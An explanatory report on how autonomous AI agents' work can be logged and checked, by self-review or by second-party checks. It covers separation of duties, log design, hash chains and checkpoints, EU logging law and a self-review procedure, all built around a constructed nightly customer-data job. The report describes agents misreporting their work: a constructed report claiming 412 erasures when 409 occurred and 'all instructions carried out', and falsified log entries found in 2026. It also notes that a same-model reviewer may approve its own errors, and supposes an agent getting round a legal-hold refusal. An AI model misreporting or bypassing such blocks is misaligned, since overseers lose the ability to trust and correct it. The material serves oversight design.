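# Self-monitoring in autonomous AI systems: work logs, self-review and independent checks

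## What is self-monitoring, and who counts as a second party?

In self-monitoring, an AI system checks its own work by reading back a record of what it did and flagging any mistakes or broken rules. The subject has grown with AI agents, which carry out long jobs while nobody watches each step. The person responsible usually learns how a job went only afterwards, and then has to decide how far to trust the agent's account and how much to spend on a check by somebody else.

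An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, email or a database. Definitions differ between disciplines, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent email, ran shell commands and managed files, defines an agent similarly, as an entity that runs on a language model and can plan and act towards a goal over repeated rounds. In each round, according to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. The model itself only writes text. A separate program, the *harness*, runs the loop, executes the commands and returns the results, so every action passes through the harness, where someone can record it outside the model.

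How much checking an agent needs depends on its autonomy as well as its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without the user's involvement, from capability, which is how well it performs on benchmarks. A mediocre agent that never stops for approval leaves more work unchecked than an excellent one that asks at every step.

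Some scales of autonomy include self-monitoring in their levels. On the six-level scale of Mirsky (2025), which *Agents of Chaos* uses, an agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, while an agent at level 3 also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a human. *Agents of Chaos* puts its own agents at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owner. The study came out in February 2026, and newer agents may do better. Where it describes what an agent "believed", it means only the agent's observable behaviour and self-reports. Similarly, "self-monitoring" means only that a model produced a verdict on a record of its own work, and implies nothing about inner awareness.

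### The three layers

The *work log* is the time-ordered record of an agent's instructions, actions, tool results and outputs. The *transcript* is the part of the log that contains the text the model read and wrote during a single run. It may include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that people use the chain of thought to get better answers and also review it. The log makes it possible for a checker to find errors, because without it the checker has only the final output and the agent's account of how it produced that output.

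*Self-review* is a check of the work log by the same model that did the work. Its main advantage is low cost. It needs no second supplier and no permission to show confidential data to anyone new, and it can run after every job. The model also already has the task's context, so it does not have to reconstruct why a certain command made sense at the time. Using the same model is also a weakness, because whatever led the agent into a mistake may lead it to approve the mistake, and model judges have a known bias towards their own output. A *self-report* is narrower, consisting only of the agent's own statement that it broke a rule or failed at a task.

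A *second-party check* is a check by anyone other than the agent that did the work, whether another model, another team or an outside body. It costs more, and the checker starts out knowing nothing about the job. Its advantage is that the checker has not spent hours committed to a plan and has no earlier statement to stay consistent with.

If a company opens a fresh session with the same model and shows it the log, the check still counts as self-review, because the definition depends on which model does the checking.

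This layering also exists outside AI. *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems*, a 1998 draft from the Basel Committee, the international committee of banking supervisors, describes banks in which the people responsible for a function assess their own controls. Senior management then reviews the documentation and the results. The committee considered these separate evaluations slow because they typically catch problems after the fact, but valued them as a fresh look at the whole system.

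### A constructed example

A hypothetical company rents a language model and has built an agent on it to run its nightly customer-data job. The agent starts at midnight and works through four stages: intake, deletion, billing and reporting. When it reaches each stage, it receives three instructions, each from a different team. Staff read its report at eight in the morning.

| No. | Stage | Instruction | Team |
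|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | Load every customer record that changed since the last run. | Data engineering |
| 2 | Intake | Mark an account as closed if its owner has asked to leave. | Customer support |
| 3 | Intake | Reject any file that fails its integrity check. | Security |
| 4 | Deletion | Erase the name, address and contact details of every closed account before the stage ends. | Privacy |
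| 5 | Deletion | Leave accounts under a legal hold untouched. | Legal |
| 6 | Deletion | Work in batches of at most 500 accounts. | Infrastructure |
| 7 | Billing | Send a final invoice to the owner of every account that closed since the last run. | Finance |
| 8 | Billing | Take names and addresses from the live customer database and nowhere else. | Data quality |
| 9 | Billing | Never send the same invoice twice. | Payments |
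| 10 | Reporting | State how many accounts each stage handled. | Operations |
| 11 | Reporting | Put no personal data in the report. | Privacy |
| 12 | Reporting | List every instruction that the run did not carry out. | Internal audit |

The work log for one night contains these twelve instructions, the agent's queries and commands, the database's replies and the finished report. In a self-review, the same model reads that log at six in the morning and judges whether the night's work matched the instructions. In a second-party check, the company's internal audit team, an outside firm or a model from another developer reads it instead.

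### Separation of duties

The rule that nobody should sign off their own work is much older than AI. Accountants call it separation of duties. An organisation splits a sensitive process into steps and gives them to different people, as when a cheque needs two signatures. Banks apply it as the maker-checker rule, in which one person enters a transaction and another approves it. The Basel Committee (2024) also uses the name "four-eyes principle" in its core principles for supervisors, and lists under it segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures.

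According to the Basel Committee's 1998 draft, when supervisors investigate major losses from poor internal controls, they typically find that inadequate segregation of duties was one of the main causes. The committee's standard example is a person who runs both the front office of a trading operation, which makes the trades, and the back office, which records them. That person has access to the money and can falsify the figures that would show it missing. The committee also lists less obvious combinations, such as assessing the paperwork for a loan and then monitoring the borrower. Even an honest loan officer who judged the paperwork sound has a reason to be slow to notice trouble.

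Computer security adopted the idea early. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 statement that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. Different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes a separation rule in its catalogue of security controls, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page. The rule aims to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". Among other things, it says that the people who administer access rights should not also administer the audit.

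The condition "without collusion" matters because two people can defeat any maker-checker rule if they agree to. The rule works because agreement is hard to reach, since the maker has to approach the checker, who may refuse or tell someone. The rule also relies on people making different mistakes. If a clerk types an extra zero at the end of a shift, a colleague is unlikely to misread the same figure in the same way.

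The second party also needs to be competent. Under the US Air Force's two-person rule for nuclear weapons, each person must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure by the other, so a bystander does not count. The checker should also have no stake in the result. For example, the Basel Committee's 2024 principles state that the pay of control staff should be set independently of the business lines they oversee.

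### When the checker is a copy of the maker

The company in the example could run two copies of one model, one to do the nightly job and one to approve it. This formally meets the maker-checker rule, with two processes, two sets of credentials and two log entries, but most of the rule's assumptions about people do not hold for the two copies.

When a model's work is reviewed by a copy of the same model, collusion no longer takes an agreement. If the model tends to misread instruction 5 in a certain way, both copies will tend to misread it, and the reviewer will approve the mistake without any message between them. The two copies are also less likely to make different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, points out that a model reviewing its own output in the same conversation shares three things with the producer of that output: training data, parameters and the conversation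 itself. A fresh session removes only the conversation. The reviewing copy is about as competent as the one that did the work, so it is unlikely to catch an error that comes from something the model does not know. Pay has no direct counterpart for a model. The nearest thing is training, and if the developer trained the model to get jobs marked as complete, that training affects both copies.

A copy of a model can still catch some of the model's errors. Outputs vary from run to run, so the copy may well notice a slip that came from chance, such as a misread digit in a long table. The second checker's value depends on how often both checkers fail on the same cases, which experimenters can measure.

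The same division of powers applies to AI systems. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) treats a separate checker as the standard precaution wherever a language model acts as judge, and *LoopSkill* (2026) describes a control system for coding agents that includes one. The system hands a worker agent's finished output, in a form that nobody can change, to a separate reviewer. The reviewer may inspect the output and decide on it but cannot edit it, and a controller then records the decision. This ensures that the reviewer judged exactly the output that the worker produced, and that no process repaired and approved its own work. *LoopSkill* calls the review a process gate and a provenance boundary, explicitly does not claim that the reviewer's judgment is statistically independent, and acknowledges that errors of judgment remain.

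For AI agents in general, maker-checker seems to work well as a control on authority, but poorly as a control on error when the maker and checker are copies of each other. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* ranks a second model's score fourth among five ways of verifying an agent's work, below automatic tests with a fixed right answer, rule checks on the text, and delayed results from real use. Human approval comes last because the ranking counts it as supervision rather than a check.

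### The audit vocabulary

Auditors use the term "second party" differently from this report. Under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) scheme, a first-party audit is one an organisation conducts on itself, for its own purposes. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner audits another organisation, most often a supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation, such as a certification body or regulator, conducts the audit.

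Self-review does not fit that scheme. The international vocabulary standard ISO 9000:2015, as reproduced in *Audit* by the European Union Agency for Railways, defines an audit as an independent process carried out by personnel who are not responsible for what they audit. This condition applies to internal auditors too. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, likewise requires first-party auditors to have no vested interest in the results for the area they audit. An agent that reads its own log meets neither condition, so its self-review does not qualify even as a first-party audit.

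For AI agents, the important distinction is between the agent and everyone else, so "second party" here means any checker other than the agent. *Outside review*, the strictest kind of second-party check, is a check by a body that the developer does not control.

| Who checks the log | Term in auditing | Term here |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same session or a fresh one | None; at most a self-assessment | Self-review |
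| A different model or team inside the company that built the agent | First-party audit | Second-party check |
| A customer or business partner | Second-party audit | Outside review |
| An independent body, such as a certifier or regulator | Third-party audit | Outside review |

The last two rows share a label, even though a customer has an interest in the result and a regulator should not. Where that interest could bias a finding, it helps to say who the outside reviewer was.

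### View and independence

A reviewer's view and independence are separate properties. The *view* is how much of the work and its surroundings the reviewer can see, including the log, the instructions for every stage and the settings. *Independence* is how far the verdict is free of whatever shaped the work. People often confuse the two, calling a reviewer "independent" when they mean that the reviewer saw everything, or assuming that an outsider must have seen enough. The Basel Committee's 2024 criteria for a bank's internal audit list them as separate requirements. The audit function must be appropriately independent and answer to the board, and it must also have full access to the records, files and data of the bank and its affiliates.

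In the nightly job, the agent that reviews its own complete log sees the whole run but has no independence. A finance manager who reads only the billing stage is independent of the agent but sees a quarter of the run. An outside firm that receives only the morning report is even more independent but can hardly check anything. If the same firm received the whole log and all twelve instructions, it would have both independence and a wide view. A wide view matters even when the reviewer is honest and competent, because violations can span several systems. For that reason, the US standard on separating duties, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's text, has organisations consider all their systems together when they decide who may do what.

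Song offers the most detailed breakdown of independence for AI reviewers, in a single-author preprint that has not gone through peer review. It has four dimensions:

- Context independence: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- Temporal independence: the reviewer makes a single pass, with no memory of earlier review rounds.
- Structural independence: the reviewer is not subordinate to the producer and so has no cause to defer.
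- Model independence: the reviewer is a different model, typically from a different developer, though this does not guarantee different training data or different errors.

Song uses a separate modifier, "information restriction", to describe what else the reviewer receives. A restricted reviewer gets the finished work without the original request.

View and independence are easy to mix up, even with these definitions. In Song's experiment, the same-model reviewer in a fresh session saw only the finished work, while different-model reviewers also saw the request in half of their conditions. Comparing the same-model reviewer with those that saw the request therefore changes both the model and the view. The first version of the paper mislabelled two of the ten conditions, one for what the reviewer could see and the other for its context independence. Song later corrected both against the experiment's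 code.

The effect of changing only what the reviewer sees was unclear. Withholding the request raised the scores of the two weaker reviewer models by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points and lowered the strongest one's by 0.2, on a measure that combines how many planted errors a reviewer finds with how many of its findings are right. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the pattern changes depending on how failed sessions are treated. These results give little reason to withhold information from a reviewer. Without the request, a reviewer can find a bug but cannot tell whether the agent did what its instructions required.

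The two properties can also conflict. Song obtains context independence by hiding the conversation that produced the work, which is easy when the reviewer only has to judge finished code. A reviewer of a work log needs that conversation, because the transcript is what they are reviewing, and it contains the agent's own case for what it did. UT Austin course slides on using one model to review another's code describe the builder as the author of both "the code and the story", and list as a common misunderstanding the belief that sharing the builder's diagnosis helps the reviewer check a fix faster.

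One way to ease the tension is to show the reviewer the material in stages. The reviewer first gets the instructions, commands and tool results, records a verdict, and only then reads the agent's explanations. The reviewer still sees everything, but the explanations can't influence the first verdict. This helps less when the reviewer is a copy of the agent, since the copy may well come up with the same explanations on its own.

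## What must a work log record, and who should hold it?

A reviewer can read an agent's commands before its explanations only if the two were logged separately. The log's design also limits what else a reviewer can learn from it. If it omits a command's arguments, for example, the reviewer cannot tell from it which accounts the command touched.

### The fields of an entry

| Field | What a reviewer can establish with it |
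|---|---|
| Instructions, with source and version | Which orders applied at that moment, and which team to ask about a bad one |
| Model version, settings and tool definitions | Whether the system that ran is the one the company tested, and which other runs may share a fault |
| Tool calls with full arguments | What the agent tried to do, and to which accounts |
| Tool results | What came of the attempt |
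| Chain of thought | Which reasons the model wrote down before it acted |
| Timestamps | The order of events, such as whether an approval came before the action |
| Permissions in force | Whether the agent had the right to act as it did |
| Handovers to other agents | Which agent had the job when a mistake happened, and what it knew |
| Human interventions | Whether a person approved, changed or stopped an action |

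Other lists overlap with this one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also counts intermediate files, support tickets and snapshots of the system's state as evidence. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives every entry a unique identifier and labels it with the model, dataset and deployment it concerns. An auditor can then find, for example, all approvals for one production system between two dates.

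Handovers and human interventions are easy to leave out of a work log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

In the nightly customer-data job, three entries from the deletion stage might look like this:

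```
Entry 118   02:14:07   INSTRUCTION
  source       Privacy team, instruction 4, version 3
  text         Erase the name, address and contact details
               of every closed account before the stage ends.
```

Entry 131   02:16:40   TOOL CALL   c-77
  model        model name and version, settings file 12
  permission   account "nightly-job" may edit customer table
  arguments    erase name, address, contact details
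               for 412 accounts (numbers attached)

Entry 132   02:16:43   TOOL RESULT   c-77
  returned     409 rows changed
```

The call number, c-77, links the result to the call that produced it. With both entries, a reviewer can see that the agent tried to erase 412 accounts and that the database changed 409. The other three might be under a legal hold, an earlier run might have already erased them, or something might have failed. The reviewer can use the list of account numbers to look up those three.

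An entry with only the tool's name and the word "success" would have hidden the difference. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) finds a similar gap in AIMS, a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

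### Testimony and evidence

Suppose the agent reports in the morning that it erased 412 accounts. The log now contains that figure, which the model may have based on its memory of the list's length, and the database's figure of 409, a count of the rows it changed.

A record that the agent writes about its own work is testimony. It can be accurate, and it often helps a reviewer decide where to look, but it will also contain any misunderstanding the agent had about its work. Reviewers of real transcripts also found falsified entries in 2026. A record from the software that executes the actions is evidence, because it comes from the action itself and the model doesn't control its wording. The chain of thought is testimony even when a separate program saves it, because the saved copy can show that the model wrote the text but not that the text gives the real reason for the action.

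The same distinction applies to approvals. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation made from a user's account in the agent's chat window before the email was sent. But the firm's policy required a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, issued by a separate program called the authorisation server. The server's log contains no such permission. If that log is complete, the email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false. The agent's log can establish only that the interface recorded a confirmation under that user's account.

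The harness runs the tools and usually writes the log, so its record is evidence about what the model did. But a reviewer may also want to know whether the harness worked properly, and its record is testimony on that question too.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, saved incomplete records. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved a record that omitted both the reply and the rejection. A reader of that record sees only one tool call and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. The researchers noticed the omissions only because their test environment kept a second record outside the harness. Across five harnesses, they judged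 that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

They also examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None had one, though three of the sixteen kept an append-only log (which accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones) written by that same software. Language models judged the frameworks by reading their source code. Two models from different developers agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, but no human annotators checked this property.

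More careful reading does not make up for a missing second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, then asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with the altered copies or the originals. The best-performing model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The models also overestimated the share of their citations that rested on something besides the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points compared with a mechanical check.

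### A second writer

A harness can write anything into its own log, but it still has to call the model and act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points, outside the harness's control. One copied every request to the model and every reply. The other logged every process that started and every file that changed. A script then compared these recordings with the harness's log. Anything missing from the log was an omission, and any log entry that didn't match the recordings was an invention or a rewrite.

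In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. That number fell to one only after they looked at the records and added more exemptions, so the later test is the better guide to false alarms.

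Both recorders were necessary. In a further experiment, the researchers set up a harness to change failed test results to passes before the model saw them. The false results appeared in both the record and the model traffic, so comparing the two revealed nothing. The other recorder had logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. The tasks in these experiments lasted at most seven minutes, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on a job that runs all night.

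Most companies already have systems that can serve as second writers. In the nightly job, the database keeps its own log of changes and the mail server keeps a list of the invoices it sent. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the agent's. The comparison is easier if both records carry the same call number. In another of Zhao's constructed email examples, the agent's log entry lacks that number and names no permission, and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour. An auditor then cannot tell whether the email broke the policy. Zhao advises reporting the question as undecidable and treating the lost log as a separate finding.

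### How a hash chain works

Someone may change a log entry after it is written. For example, if the company's operations team noticed the mismatch between 409 and 412, it could edit entry 132. Tamper-evident logging makes such an edit visible.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters.

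In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and h_(i-1) is the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses an agreed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that also includes a sequence number in each hash and puts every entry in a fixed format before hashing it. Without the fixed format, the same fields in a different order would give a different hash.

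To verify the log, a checker starts at the first entry, recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one. Suppose somebody changes "409 rows changed" in entry 132 to "412 rows changed". With made-up hashes cut to four characters, the checker would get this:

| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed after the edit | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | a41f | a41f | Yes |
| 132 | 7c09 | e2d5 | No |
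| 133 | 19be | 5f70 | No |
| 134 | c833 | 06ad | No |

Entry 133 fails even though nobody changed its content, because its hash depends on the hash of entry 132. The forger can replace the stored hash of entry 132 with e2d5, but then the first mismatch moves to entry 133. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every hash from entry 132 to the end of the log.

A secret key makes this harder, because nobody can compute a valid hash without it. An intruder who can write to the log still cannot repair the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a chain on logs of ten entries. The test covered changed fields, a deleted middle entry, swapped entries, random hashes and a forged link between two entries, with 100 trials of each. The software detected all 500. A correct implementation should score 100%, so the result mainly confirms that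 the code works. The test did not cover removing entries from the end of the log or a forger who had the key.

### What a valid chain does not prove

A valid chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, because h_i is computed the same way whether or not r_i is true. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the aider harness and making the harness falsify its own record during the run. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence that the model never wrote.

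It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an action that never entered the log leaves no gap in the chain. Zhao gives a short proof that no amount of signing can fix this, using two nights with identical logs. On the first night, the agent did only what the log lists, while on the second it also sent a forbidden email by an unlogged route. A checker who reads only the log must give the same verdict on both nights, and "no violation" would be wrong for the second. So the checker can't soundly clear either night without an outside record in which the extra email would have appeared.

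The claim that a person approved every email is therefore easier to refute than to support. One genuine email with no matching permission in a complete log of permissions is enough to refute it. To support it, the company needs a record that would have caught every exception.

Finally, the holder of the log may have rebuilt the whole chain. An ordinary computer can hash thousands of entries in well under a second, and if the hashes require a key, the operator usually has it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens AI agents' genetic designs for safety, acknowledges that anyone with administrative control of the system's log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the rest of the chain. That person can also delete entries from the end. The first 400 entries of a valid 500-entry chain are themselves a valid chain, and look exactly like the log of a shorter run.

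### Depositing the latest hash

A company can guard against a rebuilt chain by giving the latest hash to someone else. That hash depends on every entry before it, so it commits the company to the whole log so far. Suppose a log has 500 entries, and the company sends h_500 and the number 500 to an outside auditor. If the operations team later edits entry 132 and rebuilds the chain, the new h_500 won't match the auditor's copy. If the team deletes the last hundred of those entries, the count won't match. The auditor needs only one line of text each time and never has to see customer data.

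The deposit protects only what came before it. The team could have rebuilt the chain any number of times between midnight and eight. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes the same gap in its own design, where the log is unprotected from the last checkpoint to the end. The design keeps this stretch short by making a checkpoint after every round of the agent's loop. For the nightly job, a deposit after each stage would add almost no overhead and would leave at most one stage open to rewriting.

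The depositary must be outside the control of anyone who might want to change the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that an append-only log in the operator's own domain may reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator. If the worry is an over-eager operations team, the company's internal audit team could hold the hashes. A customer who distrusts the whole company would want an outside firm or a public timestamping service. A deposit doesn't correct false entries or restore missing ones, so the company still needs the second writer.

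For the nightly job, a sensible arrangement has three holders. The harness writes the work log to a location the agent cannot write to. The database and mail teams keep their own systems' logs, out of reach of the team that runs the agent. An outside party holds the hashes. The model provider's records can sometimes serve as a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger byte for byte.

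### Volume, storage and privacy

The main objection to all this is cost. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients to argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractical. They recommend logging more where the stakes are higher, and point to network security, where engineers limited log volume by recording, for instance, one data packet in a thousand.

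Sampling suits a work log less well than it suits traffic estimates, because a log of every thousandth action will almost certainly miss the one that wrongly erased an account. A better way to save space is to log every action that changes something outside the agent, with its arguments and result, and cut back on the rest. Chain of thought and the contents of files the agent only read take up much of the space, and the company could delete them sooner. It would lose some clues to why a mistake happened but could still find out what happened.

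Keeping a second record increases the storage needed. Dai and colleagues report that their ledger needs about 1.08 times the space of the records it checks, so the two together take at least twice the space of the records alone. In their experiment, the ledger took 2.78 times the space of the records, bringing the total to nearly four times, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

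Privacy is a harder problem than storage. Instruction 4 tells the agent to erase names and addresses, but if the agent looks up each customer first, the tool results in the work log will still contain them after the deletion. The simplest precaution is to log account numbers instead of the full tool results wherever a reviewer doesn't need the contents.

When the log does need personal data, deleting that data later would break the hash chain if the chain were computed directly from it. *aiAuthZ* instead computes each entry's hash from a digest, which is a hash of the content, and stores the encrypted content separately. After the retention period, the system clears the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the deletion. A reviewer can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place and what its outcome was. This protects short items such as phone numbers less well, because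 someone with the digest could try every possible number until one matches.

The records are also split among different firms. The model provider has the model calls, the company has the harness's log, and a payment or email service may have the only proof of the final outcome. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that these parties do not share their data. They propose a common format covering which model ran, which tools it called and which data it used, with privacy rules built in from the start. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) proposes shared records and identifiers to join the separate layers into one audit trail. A company can do something similar by securing, before anything goes wrong, a contractual right to retrieve its suppliers' records.

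### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, and the category includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Autonomy alone does not bring an agent under these rules, and the nightly customer-data job may well fall outside them. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 19 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*) and Article 26(6) (European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*) cover how long companies must keep the logs.

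| Provision | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Developers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging of events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system after sale and to monitor its operation |
| Article 19 | Providers, meaning the companies that develop the system or sell it under their name | Keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
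| Article 26(6) | Deployers, meaning the organisations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period |

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires. A company that builds a high-risk agent and also uses it would be both its provider and its deployer.

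None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new start dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, such as safety components of regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

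The duties leave open much of what a work log must record and who should hold it. Article 12 lists purposes for logging but sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. None of the three provisions requires a hash chain or an outside audit of the logs. If logs are kept for only six months, a yearly review could miss half of them.

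### Standards in preparation

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, and their lateness is one reason the Omnibus gives for the new dates. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. Zhao lists it as having been at stage 50.20, when members vote on the final draft, since 28 August 2026. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still under approval at the end of September. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* catalogue entry gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the ISO standard, which would leave companies less than six months before the first legal deadline.

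VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the ISO text. The draft calls for logging during normal operation, during automated monitoring and whenever a person intervenes. Entries must contain timestamps, component identifiers, error codes, severity, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The draft prescribes no fixed format. Outsiders may access the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

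These fields suit software that fails with an error message. An agent can also break an instruction while every command succeeds, and an error log would not show this. VDE's summary mentions no field for the source of an instruction or the permission behind an action. Unless the final text adds them, a company whose log meets the standard would have to add them itself before anyone could check whether its agent followed instructions.

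## How does an AI review its own log, and which errors does it find?

The agent itself is the cheapest reviewer if the log is good. At the end of the job, the harness sends the log back to the model with a prompt to list any mistakes. "Check your work" is a poor prompt because it doesn't specify what counts as a mistake. Researchers published far more specific review prompts in 2026, and a self-review can borrow from them.

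### The procedure

A workable version has six steps:

1. Restate the task and its limits. The model copies the instructions and permissions out of the log instead of relying on its own summary of them.
2. Read the whole log.
3. Compare each action with what the instructions and permissions allowed at that moment.
4. Compare each claim with a tool result. A claim with no result behind it goes on the list as unsupported, even if it is probably true.
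5. List the deviations and trace each one back to the entry where it began.
6. Correct the mistake, stop, or escalate to a person.

Step 2 matters because reviewers do worse when they see a log in pieces. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the logs of 220 failed runs, along with the correct answer to each task, and asked which step had decided the failure. Models identified the right step in 16.7% of cases when they received the log one step at a time, 28.1% when they received it all at once, and 30.3% when they could move around in it and choose which fields to fetch.

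For step 5, the reviewer needs to know which irregularities matter. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a surface irregularity, such as a repeated tool call, an anomaly. An error is a deviation, such as a forgotten constraint, that helped cause the bad result, and a failure is the bad result itself. Their review system has to link errors to failures in a causal graph. It beat general-purpose agents, including Claude Code and Codex, by an average of 9.0 points under lenient scoring and 4.9 under strict scoring. AI systems wrote the reference diagnoses for that comparison, but the researchers found that these closely matched human experts' diagnoses of the same logs.

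The first visible error often occurs late in the run. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs the reviewer to find the first failure, because "the terminal error is only a symptom". *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) similarly instructs the reviewer to favour the earliest step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly but still went wrong.

A sensible rule for step 6 is that the agent corrects a mistake only if the fix is reversible and within its permissions. It stops if continuing would add to the damage, and escalates if the decision belongs to someone else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a named human sign any diagnosis that changes who is accountable or what needs repair.

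### The procedure on the nightly job

At six in the morning, the agent reviews the log of its customer-data job. These entries matter:

```
119  02:14:07  INSTRUCTION  Legal, no. 5: leave accounts under a legal hold untouched
129  02:16:30  TOOL CALL    c-76  list all accounts marked as closed
130  02:16:31  TOOL RESULT  c-76  412 accounts
131  02:16:40  TOOL CALL    c-77  erase name, address, contact details for 412 accounts
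132  02:16:43  TOOL RESULT  c-77  409 rows changed
388  05:31:12  REPORT       Deletion: 412 accounts erased. All instructions carried out.
```

The agent first restates its task at the deletion stage, which was to erase the personal data of all closed accounts except those under a legal hold. When it checks the report's claims against tool results, the figure of 412 in entry 388 doesn't match the 409 in entry 132. It looks up the three missing accounts and finds that all three are under a legal hold and that the database rejected the attempts to change them.

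In entry 129, the agent queried all closed accounts without excluding those on hold. This mistake caused the wrong figure in the report. In entry 131, it also led the agent to try to erase data it had orders to leave alone, but the database prevented the erasure.

The agent should correct the report, add the hold to the query for future runs, and tell the legal team about the attempted deletion. If it reran the deletion for the three accounts and found a way round the refusal, it would break instruction 5.

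### Noticing, locating and repairing

In the example, the agent noticed a mismatch, located its origin and chose a repair. An agent can be good at one of these steps and poor at the others. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2023) found that models of the time struggled to find mistakes but could often fix them once told where they were. A reviewer can therefore be useful even if it only locates errors.

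Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it, either. In the benchmark from *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to publish code repositories, some of which contained exposed secrets, such as passwords. It detected them but did not consistently stop. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software upgrades, has a separate category for runs in which the agent identified an error but failed to correct it within its allotted turns.

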